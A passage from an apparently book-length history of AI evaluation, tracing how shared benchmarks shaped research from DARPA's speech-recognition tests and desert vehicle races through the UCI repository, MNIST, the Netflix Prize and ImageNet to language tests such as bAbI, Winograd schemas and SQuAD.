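In 1986 Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding with a plan to judge everyone by the same tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no system of its own to promote, would prepare shared recordings and score the results. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that no other sort of programme could have won funding in the United States then.

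The usual score was the word error rate. A person writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program lines up the recogniser's output with this transcript and counts the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the transcript has N words, the word error rate is (S + D + I)/N.

If a traveller says "show me flights from Boston to Denver on Monday" and the recogniser prints "show me the flights from Austin to Denver Monday", it has added "the", replaced "Boston" with "Austin" and dropped "on". That is three errors in nine words, a word error rate of 33%. The wrong city would send the traveller to the wrong airport and the other two mistakes are harmless, but all three count equally. The earlier programme had counted misunderstandings, which is closer to what a user cares about. Word errors are simpler to count, because a program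 can count them for any subject once somebody has typed the transcript.

The measure also gives credit for partial success. Suppose a system gets each word right 65% of the time, independently of the others. It would get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 1.3% of the time, so a test that counted perfect sentences would put it near the floor. The word error rate would be 35%, and an improvement of a few points would be easy to see. Each hour of speech also contains thousands of words, which keeps the effect of chance small. (Real errors tend to cluster, so both advantages are somewhat smaller in practice.)

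*Datasets* quotes Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher who lived through these changes. In his view, Wayne's tests allowed funding to start because they made the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof", a direct reply to Pierce's accusation. The tests allowed funding to continue because funders could see progress from year to year, and a chart of falling error rates helped to sell the programme to other sponsors. The tests also changed how people worked, and researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

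Church's account is plausible and fits nearly three decades of steady funding. But it is one participant's explanation, and military and commercial demand for speech technology would have helped any programme. The account explains why the tests were measurable, but not why they were artificial. To chart falling error rates, DARPA needed a test on which systems did neither hopelessly nor perfectly. This gave it a reason to begin with easy speech and to replace it once the scores were good.

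### TIMIT and the use of read sentences

TIMIT, named after Texas Instruments and MIT, is the best-known collection of recordings from the start of the programme. It contains 6,300 recordings, about five hours in total, of 630 Americans reading ten sentences each. A prototype appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988 and an improved version in October 1990. According to *Datasets*, most of the readers were Texas Instruments employees, 70% were men, and nearly 92% were white.

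Many sentences in TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, don't sound like ordinary conversation. One is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", and another is "Nothing is as offensive as innocence". Much of this oddity comes from the collection's design. Every speaker read the same two sentences, including the one about the dark suit, so that differences between regional accents would show. Each also read five sentences from a set of 450 that MIT researchers had written to pack many combinations of sounds into few words. The last three sentences came from existing texts and were different for each speaker, which added variety. There were 1,890 of these, bringing the total to 2,342 different sentences.

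TIMIT's read sentences were better material than ordinary conversation for studying how English sounds vary. Five hours of casual talk would contain "yeah" and "you know" many times but some combinations of sounds hardly at all, and no two people would say the same thing. Read speech was also cheaper, because the transcript existed before the recording. Like Winston's arches, TIMIT therefore had a scientific purpose that realism would have hindered, even though a practical sponsor paid for it.

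Systems were also too weak for most realistic tasks. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) dates the first system that could recognise speech without training on each speaker's voice to 1987. DARPA's first word recognition tests under the new programme therefore used sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. After a decade without funding, the field was back at its 1976 vocabulary size, though with fewer restrictions on the speaker.

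### From read sentences to telephone calls

From 1990, DARPA tested systems on spoken questions about air travel. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992) reports the third round, after rounds in June 1990 and February 1991. Volunteers pretended to plan a trip but made up their own questions, so the recordings contained the hesitations and false starts that are missing from speech read from a script. The tests covered understanding as well as recognition. A system had to turn each question into a search of a flight database, and a program compared the system's answer with a reference answer. Grading took little work because the subject was narrow and the database fixed. Questions that the database could not answer did not count towards the understanding score, although a real travel agent would have had to deal with them.

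By the mid-1990s the best systems got only a few per cent of the words in these questions wrong. Meanwhile, DARPA had begun a separate series in which people read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal* and other business news. Reading aloud was less realistic than spontaneous speech, but it allowed much larger vocabularies. The best word error rate was about 12% on a standard test in 1993 and about 7% on the following year's test. Alongside a common core test, NIST offered optional tests that each added one difficulty, such as background music or people composing their dictation as they spoke. Each optional test was more realistic in one respect and held the others fixed, so a laboratory could measure how much each difficulty increased errors.

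The move to broadcast news is the clearest case of organisers waiting for systems to improve. In 1995 NIST ran a pilot test on *Marketplace*, a public radio programme about business, and the lowest word error rate was 27%. The organisers considered this encouraging enough to begin buying the rights to a large collection of radio and television broadcasts. If the lowest error rate had been 80%, they might well have waited. By 1998 the lowest rate was 13.5%, on three hours of broadcasts containing about 30,000 words. Even on a test that large, the differences between IBM's winning system and the systems from a French laboratory and Cambridge University were not statistically significant.

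Texas Instruments collected the Switchboard recordings for DARPA in 1990 and 1991, when the main tests still used short questions and read sentences. In the recordings, pairs of strangers talked by telephone about an assigned topic. Systems did very badly on this material for years. In NIST's tests in the autumn of 1997, the lowest word error rate was 35.1% on recordings of this type and 53.7% on CallHome, which consists of calls to friends and relatives.

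| Type of speech | Lowest word error rate in an early test | Lowest word error rate in a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Business news read aloud | about 12% (1993) | about 7% (1994) |
| Radio and television news | 27% (1995) | 13.5% (1998) |
| Telephone conversation between strangers | 35.1% (1997) | 4.3% (2021) |

The recordings changed between tests, so each row gives only a rough idea of the rate of progress. The last figure also overstates the system's performance. The researchers who reported it acknowledged that most speakers in the test also appeared in the training data, and that they had tuned their settings on the test itself.

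Huang and colleagues write that progress directed researchers towards harder tasks, and that recordings went from constrained material to increasingly realistic, spontaneous speech. Broadcast news fits that description well, but Switchboard fits it less well because DARPA paid for the recordings long before systems could transcribe them accurately. A sponsor that wanted to process telephone calls had a reason to start early. The word error rate made this possible because researchers could use it to measure improvement from year to year, even when a system got half the words wrong and was useless for transcription.

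### What the speech tests left out

The recordings became more realistic, but the main test still allowed systems an unrealistic amount of time. In 1998 the best systems took about 2,000 hours, or 83 days, to transcribe one hour of broadcast news. NIST offered a separate test for systems that took less than ten times the length of the broadcast. The lowest error rate in that test was 16.1%, compared with 13.5% without the limit. A user would probably have accepted this small loss of accuracy for a system that ran 200 times faster.

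Dragon Systems, a company with customers, made that choice much earlier. Its founder, James Baker, had built one of the Carnegie Mellon systems in the 1970s, and its dictation program took 15 years to develop. According to Huang and colleagues, who include Baker, the company stood out for simpler algorithms that performed better for the computing they required, rather than for lower error rates. Its stated aim was the best recognition that could run in real time on current desktop computers. DARPA had also demanded speed in 1971, so research sponsors could measure it, but the main test in the 1990s rewarded accuracy almost regardless of computing time. This seems to have been a matter of priorities, because faster systems existed.

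The word error rate could also make systems look less useful than they were. NIST tested how well programs could find relevant stories in about 100 hours of broadcasts, and scored them by how high they ranked those stories. The best score was 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.512 with machine transcripts, about a tenth lower. Stories tend to repeat their important words, so a search can succeed even if the recogniser misses some of them.

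In other cases, test scores overstated how well systems worked in practice. Church and Hestness report that Jack Godfrey, who led the collection of Switchboard, saw systems do much worse on the tasks sponsors cared about than on standard academic tests. They note that several companies had reached error rates on Switchboard within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. They do not conclude that machines had become as good as people, because human disagreements are usually differences of opinion, while computers make mistakes that no person would make. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) is similarly sceptical of the very low error rates reported on benchmark recordings. A sponsor with practical aims had shaped the tests for more than thirty years, but the gap between test results and performance in use was still large enough to worry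 people in the field.

### The desert races

For driverless vehicles, DARPA started with a realistic task and waited for somebody to succeed. In 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA responded with the Grand Challenge, a race across the Mojave Desert with a $1 million prize. A vehicle had to cover 142 miles from near Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, within ten hours, with nobody on board and no remote driver.

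Fifteen vehicles qualified for the race on 13 March 2004, but two withdrew before the start and none of the remaining thirteen finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, about 7.4 miles, before it left the track on a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. The next three covered 6.7, 6.0 and 5.2 miles. One of these stopped at a rock the size of a football, and another could not get up a steep hill. Five more managed between 0.2 and 1.3 miles, and the other four never properly cleared the starting area.

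DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race on 8 October 2005, over a different desert route of 132 miles. Five of the 23 vehicles completed the course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. All but one of the vehicles went further than Sandstorm had in 2004. The distances are not strictly comparable, but the improvement from 5% of the course to all of it is too large for the change of route to be the main explanation.

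The race was closer to real driving than TIMIT was to real conversation, but DARPA had simplified it too. Shortly before the start, organisers gave each team the whole route as a list of coordinates, with the width of the corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. During the race, the organisers could pause vehicles by radio to keep them apart. The software had to find the drivable surface and avoid obstacles, but it did not have to plan a route or deal with traffic. DARPA added traffic, but still no pedestrians or traffic lights, in the Urban Challenge of 3 November 2007, held on a closed military base in California. Eleven vehicles had to complete tasks covering about 60 miles in under six hours, obeying traffic laws and sharing the roads with human drivers and one another. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won.

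### Distance as partial credit

If DARPA had recorded only whether each vehicle finished the 2004 race, all thirteen would have scored zero, a floor effect. Recording distance distinguished a vehicle that could follow a desert track for several miles from one that hit a wall at the start. It also helped the teams learn where and why each vehicle had failed. Pierce had complained that speech researchers seldom learned this about their own systems.

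The distances vehicles cover can show progress that a count of finishers misses. In a simple model, a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile and covers m miles on average before failing. Its chance of completing a course of L miles is then e^(−L/m), where e is about 2.718. With an average of 7.4 miles, the chance of completing 142 miles is about 1 in 200 million. If engineers double the average to 14.8 miles, the chance rises to about 1 in 15,000, but the vehicle would almost certainly still fail to finish, so a count of finishers would not show the improvement.

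Detecting a difference of two standard errors between these vehicles would take about 60,000 runs each by counting finishers, but only about 20 by comparing average distances. (In this model, the standard deviation of the distance equals its average. With averages of m and 2m, the gap is m and its standard error after n runs each is m√(5/n), which gives n = 20.) Actual deserts have easy and hard stretches, so these numbers are only illustrative. With either measure, a single race is a poor way to rank vehicles of similar quality, and Sandstorm's lead of 0.7 miles in 2004 could easily have been luck.

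Another weakness of partial credit is that distance measures usefulness only loosely, because an army gets little benefit from a supply truck that stops after seven miles, or even after a hundred. Nobody learned in 2004 how any of the vehicles would have handled the last 130 miles, because none of them got that far. Distance was still a good guide to progress, because the later miles required mostly the same abilities as the earlier ones. Partial credit would be a poor guide for a task whose difficulty lay almost entirely in its final step.

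### How much the sponsor could change

The desert race is strong evidence against the simplest capability explanation, because DARPA set a task that no vehicle could complete in 2004 and still learned something from the result. DARPA was well placed to take this risk. It owed the prize only to a winner, so it kept its $1 million that year, and the teams and their backers had paid for most of the vehicles. Few academic researchers could have arranged a realistic test on those terms, so how much such a test cost its organizer depended partly on whether they could persuade others to share the expense.

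In speech recognition the sponsor's influence was weaker. DARPA wanted machines that could handle ordinary speech, yet it spent years on restricted grammars and read sentences. The organisers of the broadcast news test used a pilot to check what systems could do before committing themselves. Researchers' scientific interests explain some of TIMIT's oddity, but not the order in which the later tests arrived. The weakness of the systems and the falling cost of collecting and storing recordings explain that order better. Switchboard is the main exception, because the sponsor's interest in telephone calls seems to have mattered more there than the systems' scores.

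Switchboard and the desert race each had a natural unit for measuring partial success. A program could count the correct words in a transcript, and a surveyor could measure how many miles of desert a car had crossed. That probably made it easier for DARPA to set tasks that systems could not yet do. These two cases don't show that such a unit is necessary, since DARPA might have found judges for a task without one, as ALPAC had found readers for its translations. But many kinds of professional work have no such unit. For example, half of a letter of legal advice may not give the client half of the benefit.

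## Machine learning data sets from the UCI repository to ImageNet, 1987 to 2012

While DARPA was rebuilding its speech programme around shared tests, machine-learning researchers settled on common tests without a sponsor choosing them. Their programs, called classifiers, learned from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as junk email and ordinary email. Some classifiers were soon useful outside the laboratory. Machine-learning researchers therefore had realistic tasks that their systems could do, which Winograd and Minsky had mostly lacked. How these researchers used those tasks is good evidence of their priorities.

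### The UCI repository

In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), began to collect data sets for other researchers to download. He recalls in an article from UCI (2019) that he wanted a place where researchers in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) could share data and descriptions of it. He started with a few sets that a fellow student had gathered, and publicised the collection once he had at least 25. *Datasets* quotes Pat Langley, a machine-learning researcher, as saying that it spread so fast because it was easy to use and let authors compare their results with earlier findings on the same tasks. By 2019 the UCI Machine Learning Repository held 469 data sets, and publications had cited it more than 38,000 times since 1998.

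UCI News lists diabetes, perfume, Pittsburgh bridges and Bach chorales among the repository's subjects. Most of the data sets are tables with a few hundred or a few thousand rows. The most popular one describes 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and a program has to name the species from the length and width of the petals and sepals. The botanist Edgar Anderson collected most of these measurements in a single day. In 1936, long before AI researchers adopted them, the statistician Ronald Fisher published the measurements to demonstrate a new statistical method. The irises are an easy test, since one species is so distinct that a program can separate it from the other two without error.

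Researchers had a good reason to want data they had not made themselves. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt tested his perceptron, an early neural network, on rotated and otherwise altered copies of the letters E and X. Such controlled data helps to show how a system behaves, but researchers who make their own data can also, knowingly or not, make it suit the algorithm. Testing on well-known data sets from several unrelated subjects guards against this and suggests that a method is general. According to *Datasets*, ignorance of the subject even became something close to a virtue. Researchers who set a record in translating Chinese may point out that none of them speaks it, which implies that they cannot have tuned the system to the language by hand. Detachment from the original problem therefore had a scientific purpose, as the priorities explanation predicts.

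Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, complained that machine learning had narrowed. Fifteen years earlier, researchers in the field had done considerable work on language, planning and perception, but now they concentrated on making simple classifiers more accurate. He thought the UCI repository had contributed by making such experiments very easy to run. He also blamed companies' interest in data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, because it rewarded work on classification. This commercial interest suggests that classification had practical value, even if few people needed to classify irises. Langley said research on learning for harder tasks had grown, but specialists in language, vision and planning were doing most of it.

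### Drummond's objection

Real measurements can still misrepresent the setting they came from. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Chris Drummond argued that the UCI data sets were not a sample of any "real" world, and that the cases within a set were probably not a random sample of their subject. Two of the sets contain credit applications, with very different numbers of approvals. Drummond thought the difference was more likely to come from how people collected the data than from how lenders behaved. Another set tests whether a program can recognise splice sites in DNA sequences, where a cell cuts and rejoins genetic material. Half of the examples are positive, but in actual DNA the ratio of positive to negative is closer to 1 to 20.

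Suppose a program recognises 95% of true splice sites and correctly rejects 95% of other sequences. On the balanced test, 95% of its picks are genuine. In DNA with one site for every 20 other sequences, it would find 0.95 true sites for every false alarm, so only about 49% of its picks would be genuine. Its accuracy is 95% in both settings, but about half of a biologist's laboratory checks on the DNA picks would be spent on false alarms.

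Drummond blamed reviewers for much of the field's reliance on these data sets. A paper typically needed many tables of results and a statistical test to get into a major conference or journal, and reviewers rejected new ideas that lacked them. He thought this also discouraged work on qualities that nobody could measure. Early researchers had cared a great deal about whether a person could understand how a classifier reached its decisions, but interest had declined, partly because there was no way to score this. He wanted researchers to choose and justify their own methods of evaluation rather than adopt a more realistic standard test.

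### Wagstaff's survey

Kiri Wagstaff, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made a similar complaint at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2012. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from the previous year's ICML, excluding those shared with other conferences. Of the 152, 148 reported experiments (97%, though the paper says 93%). The table shows what those 148 papers did. Synthetic data means data researchers generated themselves.

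| What the paper did | Papers | Share of the 148 |
|---|---|---|
| Used synthetic data | 57 | 39% |
| Used UCI data | 55 | 37% |
| Used only UCI data, synthetic data or both | 34 | 23% |
| Interpreted the results in the domain the data came from | 1 | 1% |

The third row implies that 114 papers, or 77%, used at least some data from elsewhere, so the field did not depend on the repository alone. The last row is more damaging. Interpreting a result in its domain requires explaining what it means for the people who work there. Wagstaff gives examples from two popular UCI data sets. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for botanists classifying irises, but somebody about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Researchers had competed for years to build the best iris and mushroom classifiers, but she saw no sign that botany or mycology had benefited.

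Wagstaff gives two reasons for the missing interpretations. The first is that interpretation is hard, and machine-learning researchers are rarely experts in the subjects their data come from. The second is that nobody required it. Reviewers did not ask which errors were common, why the authors had chosen these data sets, or whether a gain in accuracy mattered to anyone. Wagstaff adds that even authors who had worked with qualified experts gave little space to interpretation. A lack of expertise can't explain the omission in those cases.

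The rules for publication also discouraged the other work that a useful system requires. Authors had to show a "machine learning contribution", which reviewers often took to mean a new algorithm or theoretical analysis. Reviewers gave little credit for finding a problem worth solving, collecting the data or persuading users to adopt the result. In 2010, ICML tried a track for invited application papers but did not review them.

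Realistic tasks were available. Wagstaff writes that machine learning had "effectively solved" junk email detection and machine translation. This overstated the quality of translation systems in 2012, but her argument holds because junk email detection was certainly a useful task within reach. She also describes a system that detected oxygen deprivation in babies before birth. It caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false alarm rate of 7.5%, and its developers were moving on to clinical trials. These successes show that some researchers were working on real problems, so Wagstaff's criticism applies to what the field's leading venues asked for and rewarded.

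Wagstaff's survey covers one conference in one year, so it cannot show whether the habit was growing or how common it was elsewhere. She does quote the editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, who complained in 1992 that researchers used the Irvine data sets to measure accuracy without regard to any larger task. The survey also counts data sources rather than motives. A paper that used hospital records could be as detached from medicine as one that used measurements of iris flowers, and someone who wrote a purely technical paper might have published an application elsewhere.

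### Two replies

Neil Lawrence, who worked on computational biology, attended the 2012 conference and replied in *Machine Learning as Engine Design* that year. He compared machine-learning researchers to engine designers, who measure an engine's maximum power on a test rig. The result does not show how the engine will feel in a family car, but it is still informative, and an engine that fails on the rig is probably no good on the road. Lawrence saw a standard test of handwritten digits as this kind of power test. He compared Wagstaff to a visitor who walks into an engine laboratory and shouts at the staff for not producing finished cars.

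He also thought that she had singled out a minority of papers and an outdated problem. ICML was mainly a conference about methods, so he was not surprised that 23% of the papers used only UCI or synthetic data. He saw high and sustained demand for the field's methods as the proper measure of its success. Demand is some evidence that the methods were useful, but it does not show that the standard tests had identified the most useful ones, since users might have found those by trying the methods themselves.

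Mikio Braun, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, partly agreed with Wagstaff in *Is Machine Learning Losing Impact?*. He said that groups like his, which worked on brain-computer interfaces and computer security, eventually had to publish in the journals and conferences of those fields, so a survey of ICML would miss much of their applied work. He defended abstraction as one of the main reasons to have a separate discipline, because it lets people transfer methods between applications. But he confirmed that machine-learning conferences seldom accepted papers on applications unless they also contributed a new method, and he thought the field lost useful insights into its methods' limits as a result. He also had the impression that colleagues dismissed putting a system into service as mere "programming".

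Both replies defend the field's priorities. Neither Lawrence nor Braun argues that researchers used simple data sets because classifiers were too weak to handle harder ones, though this would have been an obvious defence if they had believed it.

### From government forms to MNIST

The handwritten digits that Lawrence had in mind, known as MNIST, came from a practical problem. NIST, the standards body that scored DARPA's speech tests, had released a collection of handwriting from printed forms. About 2,000 US Census Bureau employees supplied the training examples and 500 high school students supplied the test examples, so a system had to read the writing of people unlike those it had learned from, as any system for reading government forms must.

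Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made the MNIST data set by mixing handwritten digits from two groups of writers, census workers and teenagers. They scaled and centred each digit and stored it as an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The images leave out the original forms, so a program doesn't have to find the digits on a page or work out which box they belong to. Mixing the writers was sensible for comparing learning methods, because a difference between the two groups would have complicated the results.

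LeCun kept a public list of digit-recognition scores on his website. In February 1999 the error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Cleaning the input could help as much as changing the method. One technique, which labels each digit by finding the most similar training examples, had an error rate of 5.0% on the ordinary images and 2.4% on images with the slanted digits straightened.

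The US Postal Service had earlier released 9,298 digits that were considerably harder to recognise than those in MNIST. People can read essentially every MNIST digit, but they can't recognise some of the postal ones. Systems could make progress on this messier test from a real user, yet MNIST became far more influential. MNIST was also much larger, which made small differences between methods easier to detect, so its popularity doesn't simply reflect a preference for clean data.

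A realistic version of the task was also feasible. The 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues that introduced MNIST also described a cheque reader already in commercial use, which processed several million cheques a day. Such a system has to find the amount on the cheque, separate digits that touch, and get every digit right. With an error rate of 0.8% per digit, and independent errors, it would misread about 4% of five-digit amounts. A bank can reduce the damage by sending doubtful cheques to a clerk, but the usual MNIST score doesn't measure how well a program flags doubtful digits.

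The cheque reader is strong evidence against the capability explanation for MNIST, because the same people had built both the realistic system and the artificial test. The cost explanation is still possible, since anyone could download MNIST, but a bank could hardly publish its customers' cheques.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out films by post, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how subscribers would rate films, a problem it had to solve in order to recommend them. It released about 100 million ratings, in which roughly 480,000 subscribers had given 17,770 films between one and five stars. These ratings covered only about 1.2% of the possible pairs of subscriber and film. Contestants had to predict about three million other ratings that Netflix kept secret, using half for a running leaderboard and half to choose the winner.

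The Netflix contest lasted nearly three years and drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Researchers had proposed matrix factorisation for film recommendations in 1998. The method describes each film and each subscriber by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Its advantage over the usual approach of finding subscribers or films with similar ratings became clear only with the Netflix leaderboard. A realistic problem could therefore help researchers compare methods, at least when it came with plenty of data and automatic scoring.

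The Netflix Prize task was still simpler than running a recommendation service. Contestants predicted ratings for films that people had already chosen to rate, and their scores did not measure whether subscribers would enjoy their evenings more or cancel less often. But Netflix supplied the tasks, the data and the prize, and thousands of teams took part. As with DARPA's desert races, researchers were willing to work on a sponsor's problem once it had been made convenient for them.

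Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009 but later cancelled it over privacy. It had replaced subscribers' names with numbers in the first contest's data, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some subscribers by matching their ratings with those posted under real names on IMDB, a public film database. Class action lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry followed. The obstacle to the second contest was that real customer data can expose the customers, not that systems were too weak or a benchmark too expensive. The first contest had succeeded, and Netflix could presumably have afforded another prize. Many realistic tasks carry the same privacy risk, including those that use the law firm's client files, while measurements of irises do not.

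### ImageNet and its dogs

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web, was realistic in a different respect, because nobody had posed the pictures for a computer. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "chair" under "furniture". They searched for each noun on image search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to say whether each picture matched its category. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. The first release, in 2009, had about 5,000 categories with an average of 600 images each.

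Having untrained workers label photographs made a huge data set affordable, but it also limited what the data set could test. A worker with no special training can decide in seconds whether a photograph shows a chair, but couldn't judge whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether a chair is safe to sell. Cost therefore explains much of ImageNet's form.

The weakness of early systems does not explain the choice of categories in ImageNet's annual contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Most researchers use "ImageNet" to mean the 2012 classification task, which has 1,000 categories. Of these, 118 are breeds of dog, while only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. *Datasets* says the exact reasons for the selection are unclear, but notes that vision researchers at the time wanted to make progress on problems with many classes, some of them very similar. Dog breeds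 suited that aim. A designer who was only trying to accommodate weak systems would have avoided them, because similar breeds are much harder to tell apart than unrelated objects. The organisers made the task harder without making it more like the work people do, which suggests that they had a technical goal.

The evidence from ImageNet on Lawrence's comparison with engine tests is also mixed. Benjamin Recht and colleagues later built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by about as much as the field had gained in five years, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. The original tests were thus a good guide to which method was better, but not to how accurate it would be elsewhere. Even the ranking can change when the new material is very different. In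 the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival method, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks declined, but neural networks were clearly better on ImageNet.

Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks grew out of little more than common sense and intuition, and that they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". ImageNet, for example, became useful even though few people needed its 1,000 categories, because engineers often take a network trained on its photographs and train it further on their own images.

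### What papers value and which data they reuse

Two later studies counted habits that Wagstaff had described from a single conference. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from the two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half of them from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They marked every sentence in the main framing sections that presented a quality as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and novelty in 77%. 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Birhane and colleagues also found that papers reused the same data sets for years or decades without criticism, even where the data did not represent realistic uses.

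These counts support the priorities explanation, but they reflect how authors presented their work to reviewers. An author might care about hospitals but leave them out because space was short and reviewers wanted to read about accuracy. The sample was also made up of the most influential papers rather than typical ones. Two readers marking the same paper agreed only moderately on its values, though the team was much more consistent about which values were most common overall.

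In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues examined which data sets researchers used between 2015 and 2020, grouping papers by task, such as face recognition. They measured how concentrated use was within each task with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all data sets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, if 100 uses are spread over five data sets as 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5, the coefficient is 0.60. By 2020 the median coefficient across tasks was also 0.60, and concentration had risen since 2015. Data sets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

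Researchers also borrowed heavily from other tasks. In more than half of the communities that worked on computer vision, at least 71.9% of the data-set use involved data that somebody had created for a different purpose. Only about 7% of papers on generating images used a data set designed for that task. Better-suited data often existed, since most communities had created more data sets than they had borrowed, but researchers used the new ones less. The cost of collecting data cannot fully explain this, because somebody had already paid it. A familiar data set let an author show an improvement that reviewers would recognise. (A borrowed data set is not necessarily unrealistic, and the study relied on a catalogue that volunteers had partly compiled, with some errors in how it labelled tasks.)

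The people who built data sets also got less credit than those who invented algorithms. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the field had long undervalued such work, often dismissing it as a mere "engineering exercise". NeurIPS tried to change this in 2021 with a separate track for papers on data sets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted it would be enough to get researchers to use more varied data, because a few well-resourced institutions had produced most of the benchmarks in use. They also wanted funding for people at poorer institutions to build data sets.

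Researchers who worked on language borrowed data sets less often and created a larger share of the ones they used. Half of their communities borrowed less than 27.4% of the time. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to obtain and label than other material, or that larger communities may be better able to support their own tests.

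## Language understanding tests from bAbI to MMLU, 2015 to 2021

Designers of language tests often published their reasons for choosing their tasks. Between 2015 and 2021, the systems they tested changed from small neural networks that learned a single task to large language models, which learn to predict words in huge amounts of ordinary text (a stage called pretraining) before being given a task. The papers that introduced the best-known tests also report the first scores, and some predict how hard further progress will be, so they show what researchers believed as well as what systems could do.

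### bAbI

In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) at Facebook presented 20 kinds of question, known as the bAbI tasks, which they called toy tasks. A program resembling a text adventure game moves characters between rooms, has them pick things up, and turns the events into short sentences. In one story, John is in the playground, John picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. A system has to combine the first two sentences to say where the football is. Other tasks involve counting, negation or finding a route. The vocabulary is about 150 words, smaller than SHRDLU's.

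The group's long-term aim was a program that could hold a conversation, but conversation is hard to grade automatically, so they used questions with one-word answers, which are either right or wrong. They also wanted to know why systems failed. Other researchers were using school science exams, but a single exam question may require common sense, deduction and working out what a pronoun refers to, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of these the system lacks.

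The bAbI tasks helped diagnose faults in systems. Their creators' own system, a neural network that stored earlier sentences, unexpectedly got only about half of the yes/no questions right. The creators traced the fault to its method of scoring answers, which could not relate a question, a fact and a "yes" or "no" all at once. After they changed the method, the system scored 100%.

Another reason Weston and colleagues used artificial stories conflicts with the capability explanation. Very simple methods, such as counting which short sequences of words are common, work well given enough real text. Weston and colleagues thought these methods were far from understanding language, and worried that working with real data kept researchers attached to them instead of looking for better ones.

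A system passed a bAbI task if it reached 95% accuracy. The researchers' best system averaged 93% and passed 16 of the 20 tasks, but during training it was told which sentences contained the relevant facts. A common type of neural network that learned only from questions and answers averaged 49% and passed none. The researchers wrote that the tasks were no substitute for real data, and that a method that did well on them should also be shown to work on real data.

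### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in about 2010 and named it after Winograd's example of the councilmen and the demonstrators. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other, and the system has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern offered such questions as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

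The pairing is an experimental control. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it averages 50% on a test that uses one sentence from each pair at random. Such pairs rarely occur in ordinary writing. The designers also collected pronouns from novels and newspapers, including a line from *Little Women* in which Mrs March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that resolving pronouns in existing text is a useful task in a way that solving schemas is not. But without a matching sentence, nobody can be sure that a system used common sense rather than some clue in the sentence's structure.

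Researchers preferred Winograd schemas even though pronouns from existing text were easier to collect and just as easy to grade. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the schemas himself, at about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

A 2016 contest began with 60 questions about what pronouns in natural text referred to. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz had promised questions that were easy for people and required no specialist knowledge. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that the best of the six systems entered scored 58%, no prizes were awarded and no second round was held. The systems of 2016 therefore could not handle the more realistic version of the task either. In November 2019, a pretrained model got 90.1% of the Winograd schemas right, compared with about 95%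 for people.

### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) released *SQuAD*, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Online workers wrote the questions, and every answer is a stretch of text from the article. For example, a worker might read a passage on Barq's root beer and ask who created it, and the system would have to pick out "Edward Barq". The score, called F1, gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one. The first system scored 51.0% and people scored 86.8%. The designers took this gap as a sign that the dataset was a good challenge problem.

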